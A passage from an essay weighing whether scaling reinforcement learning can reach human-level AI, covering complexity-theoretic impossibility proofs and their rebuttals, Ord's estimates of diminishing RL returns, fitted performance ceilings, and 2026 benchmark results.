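Here s is a situation, B_s is the set of things a person might do in it, B is the set of all behaviours, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. The margin ε(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and Dr. Ingenia's program only has to succeed slightly more often than that.

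In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives n-bit strings, each with a yes-or-no label. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no program of that length does appreciably better than chance, and the solver has to find out which. A solver with a good enough learning method could train it on some of the strings and test it on the others, and a score above chance would mean that a short program exists. But Perfect-vs-Chance is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most theorists believe that no feasible method solves NP-hard problems in general.

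Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the central error in the fourth step. Dr. Ingenia needs a method that works on examples of human behaviour. To solve Perfect-vs-Chance, the method would have to work on examples from any source that a computer can feasibly sample, including sources that look nothing like human behaviour. The proof uses the same symbol for both kinds of examples. It shows that no feasible method can learn from every such source. Theorists already knew this, as the example of RSA shows.

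Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would make image recognition intractable. The mathematics does not change when the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection, take the place of human behaviour. Yet neural networks learned to classify those photographs in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

The other steps have weaknesses too. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier than a real engineer's, so the real task must be at least as hard. Guerzhoy replies that they made the task easier in some ways but harder in another, by requiring success on arbitrary examples. For the third step, proving that human-like behaviour is hard to learn requires a mathematical definition of it, which nobody has.

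Someone might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are infeasible to learn from examples. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do long computations on paper. If the training data include what they write, learning may become much easier, as it does for parity. Without this written work, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, like guessing messages encrypted with a secret key. Most algorithms that people carry out may also exist as computer code, which a model can learn from directly.

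A repaired proof would also have to account for *inductive bias*, a learner's built-in preference for some solutions over others. Image recognition, for example, first worked well with convolutional networks, whose structure suits natural images. Perhaps no learner has a suitable bias for human-level intelligence, but nobody has proved that.

Guerzhoy's rebuttal succeeds without showing that human-like intelligence is learnable, and he doesn't claim that it does.

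Even if the proof had held, it would not have ruled out superhuman ability, because a system can surpass people without imitating them. AlphaZero, for example, surpassed human players without learning to predict human moves.

Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*. The argument supposes that no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language unless P equals NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Since such creatures exist, it would follow that either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This leaves out a third possibility, because intractability describes how the resources needed grow as problems get larger, and evolution only had to solve a problem of one size. Solving it could have taken enormous resources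 and still been feasible on a planet over billions of years.

The same paper sorts well-known sceptical arguments by the kind of limit they imply, and finds that surprisingly many concern learnability. One is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the open question is whether it can learn one from text.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the first step, which van Rooij and colleagues grant. They argue that no feasible model can capture the behaviour of complex systems such as people, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore mathematically impossible. They also dispute the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which holds that a universal computer can simulate any physical process. But a machine can prove a theorem without simulating a mathematician,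 just as a program can play chess without simulating a grandmaster. Their objection is more relevant to work in open-ended environments, where success depends on predicting what complex systems will do.

### What more reinforcement learning buys

There is no proof either way, so we have to judge whether an affordable scale is enough from measured returns. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Ord estimated these returns from charts that OpenAI had published for its reasoning models. When OpenAI let o1 use 100 times as much computation to answer, the model's score on the AIME rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training computation. A later chart covering o1 and o3 fits this estimate, showing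 a rise from about 26% to 88% as training computation increased 10,000-fold.

Ord then compared these gains with the steps from GPT-1 to GPT-4, each of which took about 100 times more pretraining computation:

| Gain | More pretraining | More computation when answering | More reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From o1 to o3 | – | 3× | 10× |
| From 20% to 80% on the AIME | – | 100× | 10,000× |
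| One GPT generation | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

At first, developers could greatly increase reinforcement learning without adding much to the total computation for training, because they had used so little of it. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much computation as pretraining, so ten times as much would have added about a third to the total. Once the two use equal amounts, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5, and each further tenfold increase multiplies it by nearly ten.

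A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord calculates that for a gain the size of a GPT generation, xAI would need a million data centres like the one that trained Grok 4, and five years of the world's electricity. Patel's believer thought GPT-4 could be scaled up 10,000-fold before the spending reached 1% of world GDP, but that increase would be far too small for such a gain.

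The last row of the table is much less certain than the others. It relies on two estimates of how computation at answering time trades off against training, one of them from board games, and on the assumption that reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as computation at answering time does. If a GPT generation were equivalent to 300 times more computation at answering time, rather than 1,000 times, the figure for reinforcement learning would fall from a million to 90,000. The AIME is also a poor measure of general ability, and the charts come from a single company.

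The conclusion that returns are steeply diminishing doesn't depend on the exact figure. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability after GPT-5 before cheap scaling of reinforcement learning ended. After that, most gains would have to come from letting models write more tokens, which developers pay for every time someone uses the model. In terms of the Turing completeness argument, writing more tokens lets a model run its algorithms for more steps but doesn't improve the search for better algorithms during training.

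### Ceilings that depend on the recipe

Ord's charts show roughly straight lines on a logarithmic scale, but a score can't rise in a straight line forever. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve that levels off:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

R is the share of answers that are correct after an amount C of training computation, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. If B is 2, close to the value in some of the fits, the model makes 90% of the gain by three times C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, after which further training adds almost nothing.

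The researchers spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on these experiments, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 of which they kept for testing. For the longest run, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and accurately predicted the next 50,000. The best recipe had a ceiling of about 61%.

Several kinds of scaling raised the ceiling. A larger model with 16 expert networks beat the 8-billion-parameter model's score using a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation. Letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised its ceiling, as did larger training batches. This is good evidence for premise 4, as long as developers scale more than the length of training.

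Changes in method also affected the ceiling. In one comparison, calculating the network's last layer with more digits of precision raised it from 52% to 61%, and a different training objective also raised it substantially. With the best choices combined, undoing any single one made little difference to the ceiling, though it usually made training less efficient. Some methods that did better at first fell behind later, so scaling up the one that looked best in a short run could have led to a worse model.

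These results also make the third reading hard to test, because it is unclear which changes count as changing the method. Using more precise arithmetic in one layer seems too small a change to count, yet it raised the ceiling by 9 percentage points. If every such improvement counts as scaling, the claim that scaling is enough becomes almost impossible to refute.

A curve fitted to one stretch of training may not predict the next. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two separate runs, one on mathematics and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both a curve that levels off and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 training steps, and the two were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the computation, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight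 line, while the mixed run levelled off. Predictions were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

If forecasts can differ after one doubling, they are a weak basis for claims about a millionfold increase, which is about twenty doublings. Cheng and colleagues also derived both shapes from a simple mathematical model in which reinforcement learning only changes how often a system chooses each strategy from a fixed list. A score can therefore rise smoothly even if training never finds a new algorithm. The dispute over pass@k is also about whether training finds new algorithms.

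### The record of 2026

The most capable systems improved greatly in 2026. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

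Superhuman results also appeared outside mathematics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions. This matters because no computer can check a persuasive argument as it can check a proof, although researchers can measure persuasion by asking people whether they changed their minds.

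AI did less well on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems, solving only two within a fixed budget. Tier 4 problems have known answers, so the contrast suggests that a nearly perfect score on them doesn't predict similar success on problems nobody has solved. But we can't tell from a test with a fixed budget what more computation or a newer model would achieve.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is a reason for concern, but two cases are too few to measure how often agents fail. In September, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold speed-up of its own research. A smaller speed-up is still possible, but the report counts against the idea that models were already improving themselves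 fast enough to make up for poor returns from scaling.

None of these results isolates the effect of scale. Between one model and the next, developers also change the training data, the reinforcement learning tasks, the training method and the tools the model can use. The program around the model also affects its score. On the day GPT-6 Astra came out, ARC Prize scored it at 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with one program and 99.9% with another. The FrontierMath comparison also uses two versions of the test. Landgrebe and Smith add that test questions can leak into training data and that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, though leaked questions would hardly explain success at persuading live audiences.

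The failures don't show whether scale was the problem either. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues might have needed a larger model, more practice at judging research, or a better way to get criticism while they worked. To separate these possibilities, a developer would have to train models of several sizes with the same recipe, data and tools, then test them on the same research problems. Khatri and colleagues came close to doing this for competition-style mathematics, where a program can check every answer.
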